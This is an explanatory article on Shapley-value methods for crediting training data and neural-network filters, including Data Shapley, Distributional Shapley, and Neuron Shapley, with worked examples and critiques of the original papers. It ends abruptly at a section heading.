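# Distributional Shapley and Neuron Shapley: James Zou's methods for crediting data and neurons

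## The Shapley value and its first use on training data

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and economists have since applied it to voting, bargaining and resource allocation. It also suits machine learning, where many parts jointly produce one measurable result. James Zou, of Stanford University's Department of Biomedical Data Science, and Amirata Ghorbani, then a graduate student in electrical engineering at Stanford, published two such applications in 2020. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) assigns credit to training examples, valuing each one relative to the population it comes from. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) assigns credit to the components of a trained network.

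Stating the rule takes three terms. A coalition is any subset of the members who share the credit, including the empty set and the whole group. A performance metric U gives every coalition a score; with training data, U(S) is usually the test accuracy of a model trained on the points in S and nothing else. The marginal contribution of member i to a coalition S is the change in score when i joins, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). For a group D of n members, the Shapley value of i is

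$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of size |S| that the other members can form. So the formula averages i's marginal contributions within each coalition size, and then averages over the n possible sizes. An equivalent form imagines the members arriving one at a time in a random order:

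$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \left[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here π runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of members who arrive before i. The two formulas agree because the members before i are exactly the coalition S in |S|!(n−1−|S|)! of the orders. Dividing that count by n! gives the weight in the first formula.

### Duplicates and leave-one-out scores

Suppose a training set holds three data points, A, B and C, and U is accuracy above chance, in percentage points. A and B are duplicates, so each adds 60 percentage points if the other is absent and nothing if the other is present. C adds 20 percentage points to any coalition. The three data points can arrive in six orders.

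| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The values sum to 80, the score of the model trained on all three points. The subset formula gives the same result. For example, A adds 60 to the empty coalition, an average of 30 to the coalitions of one point (0 to {B} and 60 to {C}), and 0 to {B, C}. The average of 60, 30 and 0 is 30, which is A's value.

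The leave-one-out score, U(D) − U(D∖{i}), is an older way to credit a point and takes less computation. It is the drop in performance when the model is retrained on the full training set without that point. Removing either A or B alone causes no drop, because the other remains, while removing C causes a drop of 20 points. The scores are therefore 0, 0 and 20, which leaves 60 of the model's 80 points uncredited. Someone who discarded both A and B because of their zero scores would be left with a model 20 points above chance.

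*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, a 2024 proposal for dividing royalties, points out that duplicates are common in widely used data sets, so a royalty scheme based on leave-one-out scores could pay neither owner of a duplicated item. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work out the general case. They sort the training points into groups of interchangeable members, where any one member is enough to secure the group's entire contribution ρ. Each point in a group of m has a Shapley value of ρ/m, but its leave-one-out score is zero whenever m is at least two.

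Equal splitting also rewards people for copying data. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that if somebody copies a whole data set and submits the copy as a separate contribution, the copies collect half of the total credit, even though the model learns nothing new from them. In the example above, if A's owner submitted a second copy of A, each of the three duplicates would receive 20, so A's owner would hold 40 and B's owner 20.

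Shapley values also don't show which data points to buy together, because each value is a point's share of the credit for a result that the full set produced. A buyer who can take only two data points and follows the Shapley ranking picks A and B and gets 60 points of accuracy, while A and C would have given 80. This is Bai and Zhi's main objection to selecting data by any fixed score. In their experiments with ten groups and ten picks, the Shapley ranking covered 6.0 groups, while a greedy procedure that recalculated marginal contributions after each pick covered 9.7.

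### The axioms

Giving the duplicates 30 each looks fair, but other divisions might too. The argument for the Shapley value is that it is provably the only rule that satisfies four axioms.

- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount as each other to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal values.
- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the performance metric is the sum of two metrics, a member's value is the sum of its values under each. An analyst can therefore value a training point on each test example separately and add up the results.
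- Efficiency: the values sum to the score of the full group, minus the score of the empty coalition.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) states the theorem with all four axioms. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) proves a stronger version, in which the axioms need to hold only for the given game and for combinations of its subgames.

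Zou's papers are looser on this point. In *What is your data worth?*, which introduced Data Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) list symmetry, null player and additivity, and assert that any rule satisfying these three must equal the Shapley formula up to a constant multiplier. They also reject leave-one-out scores for failing the conditions. The same example shows that both statements are wrong. Leave-one-out scores treat interchangeable points alike, give a null player zero, and add up across metrics, so they meet all three conditions. But the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and 20 are not a multiple of the Shapley values of 30, 30 and 20. Leave-one-out fails efficiency, since its scores sum to 20 and not to 80.

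The 2020 papers partly repeat the slip. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues claim uniqueness from the same three axioms and then add efficiency as a further desirable property, although a footnote in their main text names all four. *Neuron Shapley* also lists three, but it first requires the values to add up to the full network's score, which is efficiency. The habit of listing three may go back to Shapley, whose own three axioms cover all four. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, his "efficiency" axiom applies to any set of members that alone determines every coalition's score, and requires the values within that set to sum to the set's score. For the whole group, this is ordinary efficiency. Because the axiom also holds for the group without a null player, it forces the null player's value to zero.

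Kwon and Zou (2021) later gave the correct account in *Beta Shapley*, which characterises the rules that remain without the efficiency axiom. (They use a slightly stronger null player axiom, under which a member who adds a fixed amount to every coalition receives that amount.) Game theorists call these rules semivalues. They are weighted averages of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The Shapley value weights all sizes equally, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest.

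Kwon and Zou regard efficiency as inessential in machine learning because multiplying every value by a constant breaks the axiom but leaves the ranking intact. Rescaling does preserve the ranking, but dropping the axiom also admits methods that change it. In the example, leave-one-out ranks C first, while the Shapley value ranks C last. Their statistical argument seems stronger. They took training sets of 200 points, flipped the labels of 10%, and compared the marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled points at each coalition size. The gap was clear for small coalitions but was lost in the noise beyond about 150 points on every data set they show. Leave-one-out scores depend entirely on coalitions that large. *Beta Shapley* therefore gives more weight to small coalitions.

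### Data Shapley

Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to training data, with each training point as a member of the group. Ghorbani and Zou presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019. It requires a fixed training set, a learning algorithm and a performance metric, and each point's value depends on all three. For example, a patient's record may have a high value for a logistic regression that predicts heart disease and a low value for a neural network that predicts the age of onset.

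Calculating exact Shapley values takes too much computation for large datasets. To score each coalition, the analyst must train a new model on those points alone and test it on held-out data. The number of coalitions doubles with every added point, so three points form eight coalitions and a thousand points form 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling, with an algorithm they call truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, or TMC-Shapley. It starts from the random-order form of the formula:

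1. Draw a random order of the training points.
2. Add the points one at a time in that order, retrain after each addition, and record the change in the score as the new point's marginal contribution.
3. When the score comes within a set tolerance of the full training set's score, stop retraining and record zero for every remaining point.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each point's contributions until the averages settle.

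The third step, truncation, introduces some bias into otherwise unbiased estimates, though Ghorbani and Zou report that the error is small. It greatly reduces the amount of training, because a point added to a large coalition seldom changes the score much. They set the tolerance by measuring how much the score varies when they resample the test set, so the algorithm ignores differences too small for the test set to resolve. In the example above, the order A, C, B reaches 80 after two points, so the algorithm records zero for B without training a third model. A companion method, G-Shapley, avoids retraining by making a single pass through the data and crediting each point with the change in performance after its own gradient update.

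Their first test was to find labelling errors. They flipped the labels of 600 out of 3,000 spam-filter examples, 100 out of 1,000 flower images and 100 out of 1,000 clothing images, and trained a different kind of model on each set. They then inspected the points in order, starting with the lowest value. Data Shapley found the errors with the fewest inspections on all three sets. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression on the flowers, and about as well as random inspection on the other two.

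Another experiment used records from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to predict breast and skin cancer, with 1,000 patients for each. Removing the highest-valued patients made the predictions worse, and removing the lowest-valued ones improved them. Ghorbani and Zou also tried to improve a poor training set of 1,155 skin lesion images from an image search. They deleted the images with negative values and gave more weight to the valuable ones, which raised accuracy on expert photographs from 29.6% to 37.8%. The valuation drew on 400 expert-labelled photographs that the original model had never used, so the gain did not come from the search images alone. Ghorbani and Zou say they are not proposing that anyone's compensation should equal their Data Shapley value.

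Jia, Dao and colleagues reached the same idea independently and presented it in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* in April 2019, two months before Ghorbani and Zou presented theirs. They were working with a large American hospital to build a data market in which analysts would pay to train models on patients' records, and they needed a way to pass the money on to the patients. Their axioms include efficiency, which they call "group rationality".

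Jia and colleagues worked on reducing the number of models that must be trained. To guarantee a given accuracy, plain sampling of random orders needs on the order of N² log N trained models for N points. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) explains that this is wasteful because each trained model informs the estimates of at most two points. Jia and colleagues' method borrows from group testing, the practice of pooling samples to find a few defective items. It trains models on random subsets, uses every result to estimate the differences in value between pairs of points, and recovers the values from those differences and the requirement that they sum to the total. This takes on the order of N(log N)² models. For 1,000 points, ignoring constant factors, that is still roughly 48,000 models, compared with 6.9 million for plain sampling.

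For years, Data Shapley was practical only for very small models because it required repeated retraining. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by treating subsets of a training batch as the coalitions. It uses gradients to estimate how much each subset would have reduced the loss in a single gradient step, then adds up the resulting Shapley values over the run. This made it possible to value the pretraining data of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with little extra computation. The values describe one trained model, whereas Data Shapley describes what a learning algorithm does on average.

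Even with faster estimation, a Data Shapley value as defined in 2019 applies only to one data set. Adding a single point means, in principle, recomputing every value. A record that is valuable in a seller's data may not be valuable in the buyer's. Ghorbani and Zou had already faced this problem with UK Biobank, where they wanted to choose new patients from a pool of 2,000 candidates. Data Shapley gave no values for people outside the training set, so they trained a separate model to predict those values from the patients' features. To value a point beyond a single data set, the distributional paper averages its value over data sets drawn at random from a population.

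The 2019 work also did not assign credit to parts of the trained model. The formula's members need not be data. They could be the filters of an image network, each of which detects one pattern across the image, provided that someone can score the network with any subset of them switched off. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou examined whether this approach yields useful credit for the parts of a model.

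## Distributional Shapley: valuing data against a population

A company that sells data could compute the Data Shapley value of each record and set its prices to match, but those values wouldn't hold for a buyer's data. In the earlier example, point A is worth 30 percentage points in a data set that also holds its duplicate B, and 60 in a data set that holds only A and C. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the mismatch can be especially large when the buyer has much less data than the seller. The buyer and seller could value the records within their combined data, but one of them would first have to hand over its data.

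Distributional Shapley, which Ghorbani and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, avoids that exchange if both parties' data come from the same population.

### Definition

Take a performance metric U, a data set size m and a population 𝒫, meaning a probability distribution over data points. The distributional Shapley value of a point z is its average Data Shapley value φ in a data set made up of z and m − 1 points drawn independently from 𝒫:

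$$\nu(z)=\mathbb{E}_{B\sim\mathcal{P}^{m-1}}\left[\phi(z;\,U,\,B\cup\{z\})\right]$$

This formula averages over data sets, and φ itself averages over the coalitions inside each one. Theorem 2.3 of the paper merges the two averages:

$$\nu(z)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathcal{P}^{k-1}}\left[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\right]$$

The merger works because any k − 1 points picked from a random sample are themselves a random sample. So the value of z is its expected marginal contribution to a random sample whose size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m − 1.

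For example, suppose half the records in a population are copies of A, the others don't overlap with it, and m is 3. A adds 60 points to an empty sample. It adds 60 to a sample of one record if that record isn't a copy of A and nothing if it is, so it adds 30 on average. By the same reasoning, it adds an average of 15 to a sample of two. Its distributional value is the average of 60, 30 and 15, which is 35. A buyer and a seller can both use that number without seeing each other's data.

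Distributional values satisfy symmetry, null player and additivity. Efficiency holds only on average. The mean value of a point drawn from 𝒫 is the difference between the expected score of an m-point data set and the score of the empty set, all divided by m. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the average value must shrink roughly as 1/m.

### Estimating a mean

Estimating a population's mean from a sample is one case simple enough to solve by hand. Let R² be the average squared distance of the population's points from the true mean, and d² the squared distance of the point z from that mean. A sample's score is R² minus the squared error of its average, and the empty sample scores zero.

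The first point to arrive contributes R² − d². For a later arrival, the k − 1 points already present have an expected squared error of R²/(k − 1). Adding z changes this to ((k − 1)R² + d²)/k². The difference between the two is z's expected contribution, which rearranges to

$$R^2\left(\frac{1}{k-1}-\frac{1}{k}\right)+\frac{R^2-d^2}{k^2}$$

When these contributions are summed over all sizes, the first part collapses to (1 − 1/m)R², and the value is

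$$\nu(z)=\frac{1}{m}\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)R^2+C\,(R^2-d^2)\right],\qquad C=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{k^2}$$

With R² = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Squared distance d² | Value for m = 10 | Value for m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the mean) | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| 1 (average distance) | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.039 |

A point at the average distance still has a positive value, because a larger sample gives a steadier average. The value turns negative once d² exceeds about 1.6 times R². Ghorbani and colleagues derive the same form, but a sign error in their appendix makes C too large (2.25 instead of 1.55 for m = 10), which would give a point at the mean a value of 0.315.

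### The stability theorems

For prices to carry over from seller to buyer, small differences between data points or between populations should change the values only slightly. Ghorbani and colleagues prove a theorem for each case, and both theorems assume that swapping one point for another in a data set of k points changes the score by at most β(k) times the distance between the two points.

Under the first theorem, the values of two points differ by at most the average of β(1), …, β(m), times the distance between them. The second theorem concerns one point valued against two populations. It bounds the difference by

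$$\frac{2}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}k\,\beta(k)$$

times the Wasserstein distance between the populations. This is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one population into the other.

The bounds are more useful when β(k) falls quickly. Ghorbani and colleagues prove a rate of c/k, for some constant c, for regularised kernel methods, which include support vector machines. At that rate and with m = 1,000, the first theorem limits the difference in value between two points to about 0.0075c times the distance between them. As m grows, this bound shrinks almost as fast as the values do.

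The second bound doesn't shrink as m grows. Each term kβ(k) equals c, so the bound stays near 2c times the Wasserstein distance. With accuracy measured from 0 to 1, the average value at m = 1,000 is at most 0.001, so the theorem is informative only if c times the Wasserstein distance is below about 0.0005. For large m, a cruder argument gives a tighter bound. If adding a point to k − 1 others changes the score by at most c′/k, which the paper assumes elsewhere, no value can exceed 0.0075c′ in size at m = 1,000. Values under any two populations, however different, then differ by at most 0.015c′.

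The kernel result also sets the distance between points with different labels to infinity. If 10% of one hospital's patients have a disease and 12% of another's do, the Wasserstein distance between the two populations is infinite, so the second theorem gives no bound. A seller whose buyers come from a somewhat different population therefore gets little reassurance from it.

### D-Shapley

Theorem 2.3 leads directly to a sampling algorithm, D-Shapley:

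1. Choose a size k between 1 and m at random, and draw k − 1 points from the population.
2. Train a model on this sample and score it.
3. For each point to be valued, add it to the sample, retrain, and record the change in the score.
4. Repeat with new samples, and average each point's changes.

Unlike TMC-Shapley, the algorithm doesn't truncate, so its estimates are unbiased. The number of rounds needed to guarantee an error of at most ε in each value grows as 1/ε². But the values shrink as 1/m, so ε must shrink at the same rate to be useful, and the number of rounds needed for the guarantee then grows as m².

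Ghorbani and colleagues reduce this computation in two ways. Importance sampling draws small samples more often, because models train faster on them and a new point usually changes their scores more. The algorithm reweights each change by how likely its sample size was, to keep the estimates unbiased. If contributions fall as 1/k, this reduces the running time by roughly a factor of m. The other method, interpolation, values only a random fraction of the points and trains a regression model to predict the values of the rest. The first stability theorem justifies this, since similar points have similar values.

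In practice, the algorithm can't draw from the population, so it samples from a large database. Under the same assumption about contributions, the database only needs to be larger than m by logarithmic factors. A single run also yields values for every data set size below m.

In the first experiment, the task was to predict breast cancer from 120 features of UK Biobank patients, with a database of 9,000 people and m = 1,000. In the second, it was to predict from Adult Income census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, with a database of 40,000 people and m = 5,000. Without the two speed-ups, D-Shapley took about as much computation as TMC-Shapley. Either speed-up alone reduced the computation by an order of magnitude with no visible change in the results, even though accuracy, which jumps whenever a prediction flips, doesn't necessarily meet the stability conditions. When Ghorbani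 and colleagues removed the highest-valued points first and retrained a logistic regression, accuracy fell sharply on both tasks, much faster than when they removed points at random.

Combining the two methods gave a 500-fold speed-up, enough to value all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard image classification dataset. D-Shapley valued 1,000 images directly, and regression estimated the other 49,000 values. Ghorbani and colleagues kept training fast by retraining only the last layer of a network pretrained on a larger image collection. Removing the half of the images with the highest values lowered accuracy from 77% to 68%. This suggests that the estimates pick out useful images, but the test doesn't measure how accurate each value is.

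### The broker study

Ghorbani and colleagues then simulated a sale. A broker listed distributional Shapley values as prices, and buyers who held 100 or 500 data points bought the same number again. Each buyer then ran TMC-Shapley on the combined data to value the points it had bought. The study covered four tasks, each with its own learning algorithm: forest cover type, hospital readmission of diabetes patients, body posture from wearable sensors, and faults in electric drives.

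The broker and the buyers generally ranked the points similarly. The rank correlation fell to about 0.6 in some cases, but even then they nearly agreed on the total price. On the hospital data, adding points in the broker's order improved the model about as fast as adding them in the buyer's order, and both orders were clearly better than a random one.

Agreement on the total is little evidence that the individual prices are right. If the buyer's and the broker's data come from the same population and are the same size, each side gets half the credit on average, by symmetry and efficiency. A broker who charged one flat price, set at the correct average, would match the buyers' totals just as well. The rank correlations do test the individual prices, but with a correlation of 0.6, many records could still be badly mispriced.

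The data set size has to match as well. The paper describes the broker's values as calculated for m points, the number sold, but each buyer's combined set has 2m. If so, the broker's total would be almost double the buyer's, so the small error suggests that the broker used the combined size. A real broker would need a separate price list for each data set size.

The buyers also shared the broker's population, prediction task and learning algorithm. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the task, algorithm and metric is a limitation. A hospital that wants to predict something else, or train a different kind of model, would need new values.

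### Formulas and scaling laws

For some models, a formula can replace most of the sampling. In *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values*, Kwon, Rivas and Zou (2021) derived exact expressions or bounds for linear regression, binary classification and density estimation. In linear regression with normally distributed inputs, a point's value depends only on its squared error e², measured from the true regression line, and on how unusual its inputs are. Apart from a constant that all points share, a point helps if e² is below about twice the variance of the noise and does harm if e² is well above that.

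The formula also removes the need to fit a regression to every sample. With p input features and T random draws per sample size, Kwon and colleagues reduce the number of operations from the order of mTp³ to mT + p³. For ten features and m = T = 1,000, this reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

Theorem 2.3 gives every sample size equal weight, whereas Beta Shapley gives more weight to small samples. How much the weights matter depends on how each point's contribution changes with sample size. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (Covert, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which Zou co-authored, reports that a point's expected contribution to a random data set of size k is close to c/k^α, where both c and α vary from point to point. This law explained more than 90% of the variation in expected contributions on three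 data sets with three kinds of model, and α was most often between 1 and 1.5.

Because the exponents differ, the ranking of two points can reverse as the data grow. If one point contributes 1/k and another 20/k^1.5, the second is worth twice as much at k = 100, the two are equal at k = 400, and the first is worth twice as much at k = 1,600. In logistic regression, the contributions of points near the boundary between classes tended to fall more slowly. Covert and colleagues suggest that a large data set has already fixed the boundary's rough position, so only nearby points can still refine it.

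They then used the values to choose 20 new points from a pool of 1,000, and averaged the gain in accuracy over 1,000 trials. The table gives the gains in percentage points for two of their data sets, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews.

| Method of choosing | CIFAR-10, from 100 points | IMDB, from 100 points | CIFAR-10, from 1,000 points | IMDB, from 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law for the current size | 3.28 | 2.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
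| Distributional Shapley | 2.06 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Random | 2.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Distributional Shapley did no better than chance for the small data sets but matched the scaling law for the larger ones. A single value averaged over sizes can therefore mislead a buyer who has little data, the case that motivated the method.

### Selecting data

Even at the right size, a distributional value, like any fixed score, doesn't account for the other data the buyer has just chosen. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), again including Zou, examined this problem for ordinary Data Shapley in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. They proved that if nothing is known about the performance metric, then in the worst case a method that uses only the Shapley values does no better than guessing which of two subsets will train the better model.

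The proof rests on how much information the Shapley formula discards. A game with n points has 2ⁿ − 1 scores for its non-empty coalitions, and the formula compresses them into n values, so very different games can end up with the same values. Wang and colleagues give an example with three data owners and a test set drawn equally from three sources:

- In the first game, each owner holds data from a different source. Any two owners together score 2/3.
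- In the second, owners 1 and 2 both hold data from the same two sources, and owner 3 holds the third. Owners 1 and 2 together score 2/3, while owners 1 and 3 together score 1.

Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both games, so a buyer who can afford two owners cannot tell from the values that which two they choose matters in the second game.

The theorem covers the worst case over all possible metrics, and real metrics are often more favorable. Wang and colleagues also prove that if replacing a bad point with a clean one never lowers the score, the points with the highest Shapley values form the best subset of the same size as the clean set. Their experiments fit this pattern. On clean data, Data Shapley's selections were only slightly better than random, and sometimes worse. When they flipped many of the labels, its selections matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. Data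 Shapley is therefore better for finding bad data than for choosing among good data.

### Sampling, test data and many owners

A distributional value is an average, so it doesn't show how much a point's worth varies from one data set to another. Jia and Pei (2026) argue in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* that buyers and sellers need the variance too. In their example, a hospital has a million patient records but releases only a random 500 for each valuation, so its share of the payment changes each time.

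Jia and Pei conclude that random sampling of the data is the main source of error in estimating such values, ahead of the random orders used in the Shapley calculation. Their figures support this for only one of their two main data sets. On wine-quality data, using ten times as many random orders reduced the variance of the estimates by about 40%, so most of the error there came from sampling the data. On synthetic data the reduction was nearly 90%, about what would be expected if the random orders caused almost all of the variance.

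Distributional Shapley also keeps the test data fixed while it averages over training sets. In the mean-estimation case, the score uses the true mean, which no seller knows, so in practice a validation set has to take its place. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of validation points and found that the Shapley values of the training points moved towards zero and fewer were positive. They tested only nearest-neighbour classifiers, where noise changes which training points count as a validation point's neighbours. Their proposed correction rescales the noisy values to match the spread and the share of positive values under clean validation data, which a broker with noisy data may not have.

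Routine data cleaning can matter as much. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, deleted entries from nine tabular data sets and filled the gaps with twelve common methods. The choice of method changed how the points ranked under every valuation rule they tried, including Data Shapley and leave-one-out. For one pair of methods, the rank correlation was only 0.32. They also found that Data Shapley can give lower values to rare groups, so discarding low-valued points may make a data set less balanced. They didn't test distributional Shapley, but averaging over samples wouldn't remove a change that the cleaning method makes to every sample. They argue against using data values to set market prices at all.

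In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly a seller's share declines as more sellers join a data market. They proved that the Shapley value of a seller with a fixed data set typically shrinks as (log I)/I, where I is the total number of sellers. This is slower than 1/I. The result requires the score to depend smoothly on the average features of the pooled data, an assumption that many real training procedures don't meet.

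The average value can still fall as 1/I because the slower-shrinking part of Tamine and colleagues' formula cancels out across the population. That part is positive for owners whose data pull the pool in a useful direction and negative for owners whose data pull it the other way. As such a market grows, the gap between helpful and harmful owners becomes large relative to the average payment, so a broker who paid everyone the average would increasingly underpay the helpful ones.

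## Neuron Shapley: finding the filters a network depends on

Neuron Shapley applies the Shapley formula to a trained network. The members of the group are the network's filters, and a coalition is a version of the network in which only some of the filters work. Ghorbani and Zou score each version without retraining it, so one evaluation takes a pass through the network, whereas Data Shapley requires a whole training run.

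### Switching filters off

To ablate a filter, Ghorbani and Zou fix its output at its average over a set of validation images. This removes the information the filter carries about each image but preserves the average signal that later layers receive, which setting the output to zero would shift. Because ablation keeps this average, a filter whose output barely varies gets a value near zero, even if the network needs that nearly constant output.

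The performance metric V can be any score computed from the network's outputs, such as overall accuracy, recall on one class, or accuracy for one group of people. It doesn't need to have a gradient. Because Shapley values are additive, several hospitals could each value the filters on their own patients and add up the results without sharing test data.

### Earlier rankings of neurons

The idea of ranking neurons by their Shapley values predates Neuron Shapley. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, calculated the values from experiments that disable several parts of a network at once. They applied the method to a simulated nervous system and to data from reversible deactivation experiments. Leon (2014), in *Optimizing neural network topology using Shapley value*, used the values to prune artificial networks.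 Keinan and colleagues had a working method ten years before Leon, although the thesis *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) credits Leon with bringing the Shapley value to neural networks.

These networks were small. Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018) report in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* that Leon's pruned networks had at most four hidden neurons. They themselves started with 40 hidden neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits, and retrained briefly after each round of pruning. Shapley pruning clearly beat random and weight-based pruning only when fewer than about twelve neurons remained. Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, then ranked the filters within each layer of image networks.

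A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper named as precedents the work of Leon, Stier, and Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, whose 2019 paper was *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*. That paper values input features such as pixels, but its method could also value a layer's neurons by treating them as inputs. Four months after *Neuron Shapley* first appeared, the same three researchers ranked hidden units one layer at a time in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020). The published version of *Neuron Shapley* cites Stier but neither Leon nor Ancona.

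Neuron Shapley's main additions were its scale and its use of a single game for the whole network, with filters from every layer in one group. A filter's score therefore reflects how it works with filters in other layers. The conference's summary review called Neuron Shapley "not the most novel method" but noted that all the reviewers weakly supported Ghorbani and Zou's paper.

### TMAB-Shapley

The larger of the two networks in the paper is Inception-v3, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes and has 17,216 filters. To make the calculation feasible, Ghorbani and Zou give up on precise values for every filter and look for the k filters with the largest values, with k = 100. They treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each filter is a machine, and each sampled contribution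 is a play. Their algorithm, Truncated Multi-Armed Bandit Shapley or TMAB-Shapley, works as follows:

1. Start with the full network and put the filters in a random order.
2. Ablate them one at a time in that order. The drop in the score is the filter's marginal contribution to the filters that remain.
3. When the score falls below a set threshold, treat the network as dead and record zero for every filter still to come.
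4. Average each filter's contributions over all the orders so far, and put an upper and a lower confidence bound around the average.
5. In the next order, measure contributions only for filters whose bounds straddle the k-th largest value. The other filters are already clearly inside or outside the top k.
6. Stop when no filter's bounds straddle that value by more than a small tolerance.

Unlike TMC-Shapley, which stops when little performance is left to gain, TMAB-Shapley stops when none is left to lose.

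Ghorbani and Zou compared TMAB-Shapley with plain Monte Carlo sampling on SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters that they had trained to classify gender from photographs of celebrities' faces. TMAB-Shapley needed 8.7% as many samples, and its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the Monte Carlo values. Truncation reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

The paper equates using 8.7% of the samples with an 11-fold reduction in passes through the network, which probably overstates the reduction. Measuring a filter's contribution requires the network's score before and after the filter is removed. Plain sampling reuses the second score as the first score for the next filter in the order. Once the algorithm skips most filters, it usually needs two new scores for each one it measures, so the reduction could be closer to sixfold.

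Ghorbani and Zou also write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use bandits to approximate Shapley values. A reviewer had pointed them to a 2019 Australian report on reward structures that discussed a similar approach.

The stopping rule is strict. After t samples, each bound lies at this distance from the filter's average contribution:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,\hat\sigma^2}{t}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)}$$

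Here σ̂² is the variance of the sampled contributions and δ is the allowed probability of error. The k-th filter's bounds always lie on either side of its value, so sampling can end only when this distance falls to the tolerance, which the paper sets at 0.0001. With δ = 0.1, bringing the second term alone down to that tolerance takes about 70,000 samples. But an appendix describes a run of only 3,000 orders on Inception-v3, after which the distance is still at least 0.0023. That run can't have met the stopping rule, so it is uncertain exactly which filters belong in its top 100. The evidence for the highest-ranked filters is better, because Ghorbani and Zou tested them by removing them.

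### Nearly intact networks

Randomly removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters, or about 20% of SqueezeNet's, is enough to destroy the network's accuracy. The networks are this fragile partly because the remaining filters aren't retrained to compensate. Stier and colleagues, who did retrain, could remove about 32 of their network's 40 neurons and still classify 90% of the digits correctly.

In Inception-v3, nearly all coalitions with fewer than 90% of the filters score close to zero. The Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, so a filter's value is roughly a tenth of its average contribution to networks that keep at least 90% of their filters. With training data, by contrast, small coalitions usually matter most.

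This fragility also limits the precision of the scores. A filter is among the first 10% removed in only one order out of ten, so 3,000 orders give about 300 informative measurements of each filter. Each measurement uses 128 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of 0.8 percentage points, while the average filter's value is about 0.004 points. The method can pick out a few filters with large contributions, but its ranking of the ordinary ones is probably mostly noise.

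### The critical filters

The large contributors stand out clearly. Ghorbani and Zou valued the filters on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested the removals on the other half:

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | No change |
| 10 with the highest values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest values | 8% |
| 30 with the highest values | About chance |

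Thirty filters are less than 0.2% of the network's filters. More of the top 100 are in the early layers than in the late ones. Ghorbani and Zou attribute this to early layers detecting general features that every class relies on.

They also tested whether dropout would make the network depend less on a few filters. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. They trained a second SqueezeNet with half the filters dropped at each step. Its accuracy was 95%, compared with 98% for the original, and its filters' Shapley values were closer to zero. Removing high-valued filters hurt it less, and it could lose almost half of its filters if the lowest-valued were removed first. Dropout therefore reduced the dependence, but removing the top 30 filters still destroyed the network's performance.

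To see what the critical filters detect, Ghorbani and Zou collected the images that activated each one most strongly in either direction, and generated artificial images that did the same. They labelled the early filters with simple features, such as white or vertical stripes, and the later ones with more complex ones, such as crowded objects or an animal's eye. The removal experiments confirm that these filters matter, but the paper includes no test of whether the labels explain why.

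### Filters for a single class

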